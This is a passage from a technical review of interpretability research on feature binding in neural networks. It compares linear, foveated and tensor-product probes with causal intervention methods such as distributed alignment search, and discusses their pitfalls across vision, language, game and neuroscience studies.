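In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested how much binding depends on choosing the right tokens. They gave a frozen image model, SigLIP, pictures of one small target among 10 to 50 distractors. The target was a red, yellow or purple circle or triangle, and the probe had to predict both its colour and its shape.

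Some distractors were lures that had the target's shape in another colour, the other possible target shape in another colour, or the target's colour on a different shape. Only the target combined a target colour with a target shape, so a probe couldn't find it by either feature alone.

SigLIP represents each picture by 729 patch tokens of 1,152 numbers each. The researchers trained the same kind of small nonlinear probe on four summaries of a picture:

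- SigLIP's own summary vector
- the average of all the patch tokens
- a "foveated" average, which gives more weight to patches that match a learned query vector
- the average of only the patches that contain the target, which requires knowing where it is

The main test used pairs of pictures between which the target swapped its colour, shape or both with another object, so both pictures had the same number of each colour and shape. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right about both pictures, which happens 2.8% of the time by chance. Probes on the model's summary scored 3.2% and those on the plain average scored 3.5%. The foveated probe scored 93.5%, and the probe on the target's own patches scored 99.3%. All four were at least 99.6% accurate on single pictures where the target appeared alone, so the low scores were due to the other objects in the pictures.

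Averaging weakens a small object's signal. If a change affects *M* of *N* patch tokens, the average moves by only *M*/*N* of the typical change in those tokens. The target was 14 pixels wide and overlapped at most four patches, so averaging would shrink a change in it to about half a percent of its original size. Varying the distractors moved the plain average 7 to 15 times as much as changing the target did, depending on the number of distractors. For the foveated average, the ratio was about 0.3.

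The probes on the plain average were apparently counting features across the picture. Increasing the number of lures with the target's shape from one to three raised their accuracy by 28 points, while the same increase in lures with the other target shape lowered it by 25 points. The foveated probe's accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%.

The plain average projects the joined patch tokens, which have 839,808 coordinates, onto a fixed subspace of 1,152 dimensions. The foveated average doesn't use a fixed subspace, because its weights depend on the picture. The target can appear anywhere, so the directions that identify it change from one picture to the next, while a fixed subspace has to work for every location.

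The same pattern was weaker in photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked about the colours of two objects of the same kind in one photograph, such as the animal above and the animal below. Probes on the two global summaries identified both colours correctly about 4% of the time, compared with 17% for a foveated probe that formed its query from the question. A probe on the correct patches reached only 33%, partly because the colour labels and object outlines were unreliable.

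### Tensor products, step by step

A single activation can hold several bindings if it contains the products themselves. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a way to do this, called a tensor product representation, which pairs each filler (a piece of content) with a role (the place that content occupies). In the Greg and Laura text, the people can be the roles and the jobs can be the fillers.

1. Give each role a vector, for example (1, 0) for Greg and (1, 1) for Laura.
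2. Give each filler a vector, for example (1, 0) for "nurse" and (0, 1) for "physicist".
3. For each pair, multiply every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector. The result is a matrix. Greg the nurse gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and Laura the physicist gives (0, 0) and (1, 1).
4. Add the matrices. The sum has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Swapping the jobs changes the rows of the sum to (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the sum differs between the two texts, whereas a plain sum of the four vectors would be the same for both.

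Recovering a filler is called unbinding. To find Greg's job, take a vector *u* whose dot product is 1 with Greg's vector and 0 with Laura's, which here is (1, −1). Multiplying the matrix by *u* gives

(1 × 1 + 0 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0),

the vector for "nurse". The swapped matrix gives (0, 1), for "physicist". Laura's job comes from *u* = (0, 1) in the same way.

Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. If there are more roles than dimensions in the role vectors, the vectors can't be independent, so unbinding can only be approximate.

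Unbinding uses only weighted sums of the matrix entries, so a linear probe can do it. In the opening example, the activation contained *a* and *b* but not their product, so the probe had to multiply them. If the network added a third coordinate equal to *ab*, a linear probe would score 100%.

A real activation needn't look like such a matrix. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximated networks' representations with tensor products followed by a linear map, which can stretch, rotate and compress them. They report that replacing a network's representations with the fitted ones changed its behaviour little, and they found such structure in seven language models. In one example, they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved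 as if the lawyer were the clever one.

### Two probes for an Othello board

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* compares tensor product probes with ordinary linear probes on OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The model's activations have 512 coordinates. Each of the board's 64 squares is empty or holds a piece belonging to the current player or the opponent.

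The linear probes have a direction for each of the three possible contents of each square, 192 in all. They are 99% accurate. The factored probe has one vector for each square and one for each content. It converts the activation *h* into a matrix *B* by a learned linear map, then scores content *c* on square *s* as

*r*ₛᵀ*B* *f*_c,

where *r*ₛ is the square's vector and *f*_c is the content's vector. With 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for contents, it is also 99% accurate, and it has 58% as many parameters.

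The linear probes have 192 directions, but because of the *K* − 1 limit their predictions use at most 128, two for each square. (The four centre squares are never empty, so 124 could be enough.) The matrix *B* has 52 × 2 = 104 entries, so the factored probe uses at most 104 of the 512 available directions. The 64 square vectors have only 52 dimensions, so they can't all be independent. The probe shares directions between squares and still gets nearly every square right.

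The researchers argue that this is more than ordinary low rank. Cutting the linear probes' weights down to rank 80 reduced accuracy to 85%. They chose rank 80 because it gives the linear probes about as many parameters as the factored probe, but the factored probe uses up to 104 directions. The factored probe was also trained under its constraint, whereas the linear probes were cut down after training. The comparison shows that the factored form saves parameters, but it is weak evidence about how many directions the board needs.

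The factored probe contains the linear probes in another form. Multiplying a square's vector by a content's vector and passing the result back through the map gives a direction in activation space. With 64 dimensions for squares, these directions almost perfectly matched the separately trained linear probes, after the researchers removed the shared offset that doesn't affect predictions. This was expected because 64 dimensions are enough to give every square its own code, but the match was still close with 56.

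The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence of shared structure. In the 52-dimensional probe, about 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belonged to adjacent squares on the board. The distances between squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. They explained 24% when the researchers replaced OthelloGPT's activations with random codes for the same boards, so part of the pattern comes from the game.

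The researchers also edited the activations to change the contents of a square, then checked whether the model predicted the moves that would be legal on the new board. Edits based on either kind of probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The researchers searched for the best edit strengths for each test case, which made success easier. Since both kinds of edit worked, this isn't evidence for the factored form over a list of separate directions. The researchers don't claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products.

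### Linear probes built from tensor products

If an activation is a tensor product, it should be possible to construct a linear probe without training it. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) did this by inverting the fitted linear map to recover the tensor product matrix, unbinding the role they wanted, and comparing the result with the vector for each possible filler. Every step is linear, so together they form one linear probe.

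The test used sentences such as "The actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The table gives the fit (the share of variance explained) and the accuracy of the probes for the subject.

| Model | Type | Fit | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding model | 0.94 | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding model | 0.92 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
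| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Across the six models they tested, the fit was 0.90 to 0.94 for embedding models and 0.64 to 0.74 for language models. They used the activation at the full stop, and suggest that the language models may fit less well because training doesn't optimise that activation to represent the whole sentence. Here too, variance is a poor guide to what a probe can recover, since the constructed probe for Qwen3-8B was almost perfect, while the one for ModernBERT, which had a better fit, lost ten points.

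A good fit is also limited evidence that the model combines words and roles by multiplication. The fitted filler vectors had at least 128 dimensions and the role vectors had four, enough for all 82 words and all three roles to be linearly independent. The linear map could therefore give "chef as subject" and "chef as object" unrelated vectors. A good fit shows that the activation is close to a sum of one vector for each word in its role, but not that the two vectors for "chef" have anything in common.

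Holding out combinations of words and roles tests for that common part. Zhang and McCoy removed seven occupations from the subject position and seven others from the object position, then refitted the tensor products for the three embedding models. The average fit was 0.95 on sentences with the held-out combinations, compared with 0.97 on other new sentences. The vectors for a word in different roles must therefore be related in a regular way.

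Their results on small recurrent networks show how a linear probe can fail even when the network has kept the information. The networks learned to perfectly reverse sequences of six symbols, each drawn from 20 possibilities. Linear probes for all six places would use at most 6 × 19 = 114 of the 256 dimensions in one network's state, so there was room for a linear code. Yet a trained linear probe for the first symbol was only 59% accurate. When the researchers replaced the state with its tensor product approximation, the network still produced the right sequence 99.96% of the time.

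### Binding against generalisation

A network can also multiply a feature by a scale and rotation that depend on the feature's position. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied a recurrent network that repeats English words one speech sound at a time. The network has to distinguish "gum" from "mug", which contain the same sounds in a different order. Each sound changed the network's state by a vector whose direction depended on the sound. When the same sound came later in the word, the vector was shorter and rotated.

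The researchers tried to replace one sound with another by editing the state. Edits that both shrank and rotated the vector according to its position worked better than edits that only shrank it, and better than a method that assumed a separate subspace for each position. If a code shrinks and rotates vectors in this way, a subspace fitted to sounds at the start of words would gradually stop matching the same sounds at later positions.

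Rotation makes it easier to tell positions apart but harder to reuse a probe. Suppose an activation is *x*₁*v*₁ + *x*₂*v*₂ plus noise, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the values of two objects and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are unit vectors at an angle θ. Estimating both values without bias multiplies the noise by 1/sin θ. Using a probe trained on the first object to read the second multiplies the signal by cos θ.

| Angle between directions | Noise in the recovered values | Signal when reusing the probe |
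|---|---|---|
| 0° | Can't separate the values | 100% |
| 30° | 2.0 times | 87% |
| 60° | 1.2 times | 50% |
| 90° | No increase | 0% |

Monkeys' brains seem to use the middle of this range. In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) analysed 929 neurons from five brain regions in macaques that chose between a gamble on the left of a screen and one on the right. In every region, the directions for the value of the left and right gambles differed by more than noise could explain. In all regions except the posterior cingulate cortex, they also overlapped more than expected by chance while the gambles were on the screen.

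The theory describes a code for two levels of value and two positions. If the code is purely additive, the four combinations form a rectangle, with value along one side and position along the other. This works for one offer, but two offers produce the same sum if their values are swapped. Moving the corners off the rectangle makes the two sums differ. The further the corners move relative to the noise, the fewer binding errors a decoder makes, but the worse a decoder trained on left offers does on right offers.

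Decoders trained on one side did about as well on the other as the theory predicted. The binding error rates are predictions from distances between patterns of neural activity, not counts of observed errors. Behaviour provides some support. In two regions, decoders for which side had the better offer were less accurate when the monkey chose the worse offer, while decoders for whether the first or second offer was better showed no such difference. This analysis used only 12 recording sessions, two of them from the posterior cingulate cortex.

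This trade-off makes results on held-out combinations harder to interpret. A code with perpendicular directions for each role separates the values best, but a probe trained on one role fails completely on another, so poor transfer between roles is not evidence of poor binding.

### One direction for a label, many for a structure

The number of directions a linear probe needs depends on how much of the structure it has to recover. If each of *m* roles has *K* possible fillers, the probes for all the roles together use at most *m*(*K* − 1) directions, while a probe that tests whether one role has one particular filler needs only one. The table gives this count for the tasks above.

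| Task | One role | All roles |
|---|---|---|
| Othello board | 2 for a square | 128 |
| Sequence of six symbols | 19 for a place | 114 |
| Subject, verb and object | 76 for the subject | 156 |

Anyone who claims that binding is distributed therefore has to state which labels the claim covers as well as the rank. At rank 10, the code for any one Othello square is compact, but the code for the whole board almost certainly isn't, so the same activations and the same kind of probe would support opposite answers depending on which labels are covered.

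Separate codes for every role would take *m*(*K* − 1) directions, which makes this number a useful benchmark for linear probes. A code can take fewer if the roles share directions, as the squares do in the factored Othello probe, but no linear probe for the same labels can need more. If binding is spread over more directions than that, only a nonlinear probe can reveal it.

A nonlinear probe can also make a structure look more compact. Feng and colleagues found a 50-dimensional binding subspace. It works for many names and attributes because they compared the person's activation with the job's by a dot product, which multiplies one projection by the other. A linear probe on the two concatenated projections could add evidence from the person and the job but couldn't check whether their binding IDs matched.

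## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

A probe can recover a label from a part of the activation that later layers ignore. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network where this happens. The network maps an input *x* to the hidden activation (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs *h*₃ − 2*h*₂, which equals *x* because *h*₂ is always 0. If *x* is either +1 or −1, a probe on *h*₁ alone can recover it with 100% accuracy, so *h*₁ is sufficient and its accuracy gap is zero. But the network doesn't use *h*₁ to compute the output, so changing *h*₁ would not change the output.

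Probe accuracy can't show whether the model uses the subspace, because training a probe doesn't involve the later layers. In a causal test, the experimenter changes the activation inside the subspace, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

### Removing the subspace

The simplest change replaces *h* with its complement, *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*. In the small network, removing *h*₁ leaves the output at *x*, while removing *h*₃ makes it 0.

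If performance drops when the subspace is removed, later layers probably depend on something in it, but that may not be the label. For example, GPT-2's first principal component carries little information about a text's topic or sentiment, but the model predicts words less well without it. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still normally use the subspace and switch to a second copy of the information when the first is missing.

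Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, compared the effect of removing a probe's directions with that of removing a subspace chosen for its effect on the model. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days there are between March 15th and June 22nd, and it answered 42% correctly. A probe on the layer 1 activations predicted the day of the year, expressed as a point on a circle, with an *R*² of 0.98. Removing the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by 0.6 points, but removing a learned four-dimensional subspace at the same layer lowered it to 0%. Removing random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average.

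Fadnavis and colleagues also measured the angle between the two subspaces. They paired the directions in one subspace with the closest directions in the other, and the angles averaged 88°. An average of 0° would mean the subspaces were the same. For two random subspaces of rank *k* in *d* dimensions, the average is about arccos √(*k*/*d*), which is 87.6° for *k* = 4 and *d* = 2,304. The probe's directions were therefore no closer to the learned subspace than random ones would be.

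The angle cannot replace the removal test, because almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular in 2,304 dimensions, even when the model uses both. The top four principal components were at 86.7° to the learned subspace, yet removing them caused an 18.5-point drop.

Removing a probe's directions also doesn't always remove all information about the label. In the earlier two-coordinate code, a probe on the complement of the best direction still reached 60% accuracy. Fadnavis and colleagues therefore also tried the erasure method from *LEACE*, and the model's accuracy rose by one point. This is stronger evidence that the model doesn't need linearly decodable information about the date at that layer, though nonlinear information could remain.

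The drop to 0% is harder to interpret. Fadnavis and colleagues call their method distributed alignment search, but they trained the subspace so that removing it would do as much damage as possible, whereas the original method trains on swaps. Random subspaces are therefore a weak comparison. The damage was fairly selective, since the model still answered all 80 addition questions and all 80 counting questions correctly. But in one run of the date test, none of the model's answers began with a number after the removal, so the model may have stopped attempting the calculation instead of getting the dates wrong.

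The rank also matters. Across five runs at rank 6, the largest angle between each pair of subspaces averaged 87.7°, so a learned subspace can contain directions that another run would not learn. Fadnavis and colleagues suggest that the runs shared four useful directions and each added two arbitrary ones. The largest angle can't confirm this, because it measures only where two subspaces differ most.

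### Swapping the contents

A swap tests a more specific prediction than removal. The experimenter runs the model on a base input and a source input, then replaces the base activation's projection with the source's:

*h*′ = *h*_base + *UU*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base).

The complement keeps its base value. Suppose the base text is "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist. Greg works as a", and the source text is "Tom is a baker. Anna is a pilot. Anna works as a". The experimenter swaps the subspace at the last token. The model's next word then helps to identify what the subspace contains:

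- "Nurse" means that the swap had no effect.
- "Pilot" suggests that the subspace contains the answer itself.
- "Physicist" suggests that it contains a pointer to the second person or the second job.

If the source differed from the base text only in its last sentence, which asked about Laura, the answer and the pointer would both lead to "physicist", and the test couldn't tell them apart.

Another advantage over removal is that the new projection comes from a real input, so its size is realistic. However, the model may never produce that projection together with the base complement.

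### Learning the subspace from swaps

Distributed alignment search learns the subspace by optimising the swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method, which works like this:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that the network might follow, and choose one of its intermediate values, such as which person the question is about.
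2. Choose a layer and a rank *k*, and start with some rotation of the activation space. The first *k* rotated coordinates define the subspace.
3. Swap the subspace between many pairs of inputs and run the remaining layers.
4. Work out what the algorithm would output if the intermediate value came from the source and everything else from the base.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make that output more likely, keeping the network frozen.
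6. On new pairs, measure how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues call this share the interchange intervention accuracy.

One test used a small network that classifies whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does, but no for (A, B, C, C), where only one does. The proposed algorithm first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. When values in learned subspaces of the first hidden layer were swapped between inputs, the network gave the predicted output up to 100% of the time. Swapping the best groups of individual neurons did so 73% of the time, so the search found a representation that was spread over neurons but confined to a subspace.

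A perfect score doesn't prove that the subspace contains the proposed value. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to classify whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace for "the first word implies the second" gave the predicted output every time. But a further search split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word. The later layers could compute the relation from the two words, so the subspace didn't need to contain it. In the network that compares pairs, a similar search for an object's identity inside the subspace did no better than chance. A binding subspace needs the same check, because it might contain a name and a job without encoding that they belong together.

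A flexible search can also produce an effect in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks that scored 50% on the task. It raised interchange accuracy when the hidden layer was far wider than the input, because there were many more random directions to choose from, but not when the layer was small. An untrained network is therefore as useful a control for a learned swap as for a probe.

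### Swaps in binding tasks

In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, Ransome (2026) compared a probe's subspace with a learned one in Qwen3-14B. Ransome calls the results preliminary. Each prompt introduced two to six people, listed the liquid each had put in a container, and ended with a question about one of them. Linear probes on the activations at people's names identified each person's place in the order of introduction with 98% accuracy.

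Ransome took the three main directions of the probes' weights and swapped the projections between two people in the same prompt. If the model used those directions to find the right liquid, it should have named the other person's liquid instead. Its answer never changed at any of the layers tested. The subspace did contain the label, because the activations for different places in the order formed separate clusters in it. A three-dimensional subspace learned by optimising the swap changed the answer in 86% of tests on 64 new prompts.

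At the last token of the prompt, the difference was smaller. The probes were again 98% accurate, and swapping their three main directions changed the answer as predicted 60% of the time, mostly when the new target was the first or second person. Swapping the learned subspace worked 88% of the time. Activations in that subspace lay along a curve whose shape depended on how many people the prompt mentioned, which would make the order hard for a linear probe to recover. Ransome notes that the subspace might instead mix the order with part of a separate code for the number of people.

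Ransome's swap may favour the learned subspace because it uses *W*ᵀ*W* in place of *UU*ᵀ, where *W* is the learned weight matrix. *W*ᵀ*W* is a true projection only if the rows of *W* are orthogonal unit vectors. If the rows are longer than unit length, the swap exaggerates the difference between the two activations and so changes the model's activation more than a real exchange would.

Swaps can also fail to distinguish binding from other ways a model could reach the same answer. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave models texts in which a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", then asked for the technician's pronoun. A model that binds pronouns to people should choose "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun should choose "she", and one that follows the stereotype of a technician should choose "he".

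Trinley and colleagues learned separate subspaces for binding, stereotype and recency, then tested all three on datasets built to separate these mechanisms. On the dataset meant to isolate binding, the binding subspace scored lower than the stereotype subspace in all six models, for example 0.55 against 0.60 in Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that the binding and stereotype subspaces overlap, while the recency subspace is distinct. If they had trained and tested only the binding subspace, its success at changing pronouns would have looked like evidence for binding alone.

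### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a swap can work by making the network do something it normally never does. They show this with a small network. The table gives its output for a base input of 1 after removing each subspace, and after replacing the subspace's contents with those from an input of −1.

| Subspace | Probe accuracy | Output after removal | Output after swap |
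|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₃ | 100% | 0 | −1 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0) | 100% | 0 | −1 |
| The plane of *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The network actually uses *h*₃ to produce its output. The direction (1, −1, 0) doesn't involve *h*₃, yet it passes the probe, removal and swap tests. It passes because it combines *h*₁, which varies but has no effect on the output, with *h*₂, which affects the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues call *h*₂ dormant. The swap changes the base activation from (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1), which gives *h*₂ a value it never has on real inputs and makes the output 1 − 2 = −1.

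Swapping the whole plane of *h*₁ and *h*₂ exposes the problem. The plane contains the misleading direction, but swapping it has no effect because *h*₂ stays at 0.

This could happen in many places in a transformer. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so information can pass from an early layer to a late one, bypassing the layers in between. Within a layer, a block called the MLP expands the activation to several times as many coordinates and then compresses it. Some directions in the expanded activation correlate with the label but disappear in the compression, while others would affect the output but hardly vary on the task.

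Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, using texts like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". They used alignment search to find two directions for the order of the names, one in an MLP that plays no known part in the task and one in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. At 100% the model gives both names the same probability, and above 100% it gives the wrong name a higher probability.

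| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

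The MLP direction behaves like (1, −1, 0) in the small network. Most of the direction's effect disappears without the part that the compression discards, and swapping the whole MLP activation does nothing useful. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The direction thus seems to depend on where the MLP sits between other layers rather than on anything the MLP learned.

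They recommend searching in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the swap, and checking more than the final output. Their own checks included swapping the whole component, repeating the swap without the ineffective part, and testing whether the layers known to handle name order write to the direction. They also tested on new names and sentence templates, since the problem seems worst when a search overfits a small dataset. Searching at a bottleneck lowers the risk of finding a misleading direction but doesn't remove it, since the small network's hidden layer is a bottleneck and still has one.

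In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. Geiger also co-wrote the Makelov paper. The MLP direction changed only 4% of answers, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues respond that several parts of the model contribute to the name-order signal, so a swap in one part can be significant without changing the answer. Both groups found a direction with a strong effect in the residual stream and one with a weak effect in the MLP, so they mostly disagree about whether the weak effect deserves attention.

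Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. A direction fitted to one pair may simply force the model to give one answer. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting each direction to many examples and testing it on others.

They also argue that removing the ineffective part can lead to rejecting a correct direction. In the small network, they calculate that *h*₃ keeps only 20% of its effect. That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length, which weakens the swap. The misleading direction keeps 40% by the same calculation, and both keep 100% if the vectors are rescaled to unit length. The check fails to identify the correct direction in this network with or without rescaling, so it works best alongside a swap of the whole component.

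### Placebo directions and strength

Random directions are usually too easy a control for a causal test. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) describes a better one in a study of a chess transformer that chooses moves without searching ahead. A linear probe could detect pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its king to attack. Shifting activations along the pin direction changed the model's estimate of who was winning, as expected if the model used the concept.

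The researchers then tried a placebo, a direction for the broader property that a king and an attacking piece are in line. It was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, but shifts of the same size along it had a larger effect than shifts along the pin direction, so the evidence that the model uses pins in particular is weak. The shifts also rarely changed the recommended move, so the test's result depends on which output is measured. For binding, a suitable placebo would be a direction for order of mention or for job stereotypes.

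The size of a shift can change which behaviour it produces. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours, one of them negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. A direction that has the predicted effect at one strength therefore may not represent the same concept at every strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced their own behaviour but produced an unrelated third one when added together.

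Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens with directions found by other means. He replies that nobody has defined which directions count as natural, and that averages of activations are odd too. The problem affects swaps less than steering, because the difference between two real activations sets the strength of a swap. Experimenters who steer should report the effect at several strengths, including one that matches the size of that difference.

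### Combining the gap with the causal test

The accuracy gap can be small or large, and the causal test can find an effect or no effect, which gives four combinations. An effect means that a swap changes the output as predicted on new inputs, and changes it more than swaps along placebo directions do.

| | Effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | The subspace is sufficient for the probe, and the model uses something in it | The label is decodable from the subspace, but there is no evidence that the model uses it there |
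| Large gap | The model uses something in the subspace, but the probe also needs information outside it | The subspace is a poor account of both the probe and the model |

The best evidence that the model uses a compact code is a small accuracy gap combined with a change in output when the subspace is edited. The OthelloGPT results are close to this, since edits along accurate probe directions changed the predicted moves. The model might still use a second copy of the information outside the subspace. To check, the experimenter can replace the complement's activations with those from another input and leave the subspace alone. If the model relies only on the subspace, the output should still follow the base input.

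If the gap is small but intervening on the subspace has no effect, the results show only that the information can be decoded from the subspace. Ransome's probe directions at the names are probably an example, although the write-up gives no accuracy for a probe on those three directions alone. The swap may also have been made in the wrong place. In the chess model, the probe and the interventions worked best at different layers, and a swap at a name does nothing if later tokens have already copied the information. A subspace that is decodable but has no effect when changed is risky for monitoring. Fadnavis and colleagues edited activations so that the date implied by their learned subspace shifted by 71 days, while the probe's error was only 5.7 days.

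When the gap is large but the swap has an effect, the model may encode the information compactly but nonlinearly. Ransome's learned subspace at the last token could be an example, because the order of the people followed a different curve for each number of people. Training nonlinear probes on both the subspace and the full activation would test this. If the gap closes, the linear probe caused it, but if the gap remains, the full-activation probe is using information that the model may not need.

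A large gap with no effect on the answer is the weakest of the four results, since a random low-rank subspace would usually give it too. It becomes informative only if swapping the whole activation changes the answer as predicted and searches at the stated rank keep failing across several methods and random starts. Distributed binding would produce that pattern, but so would a search too weak to find the right subspace.
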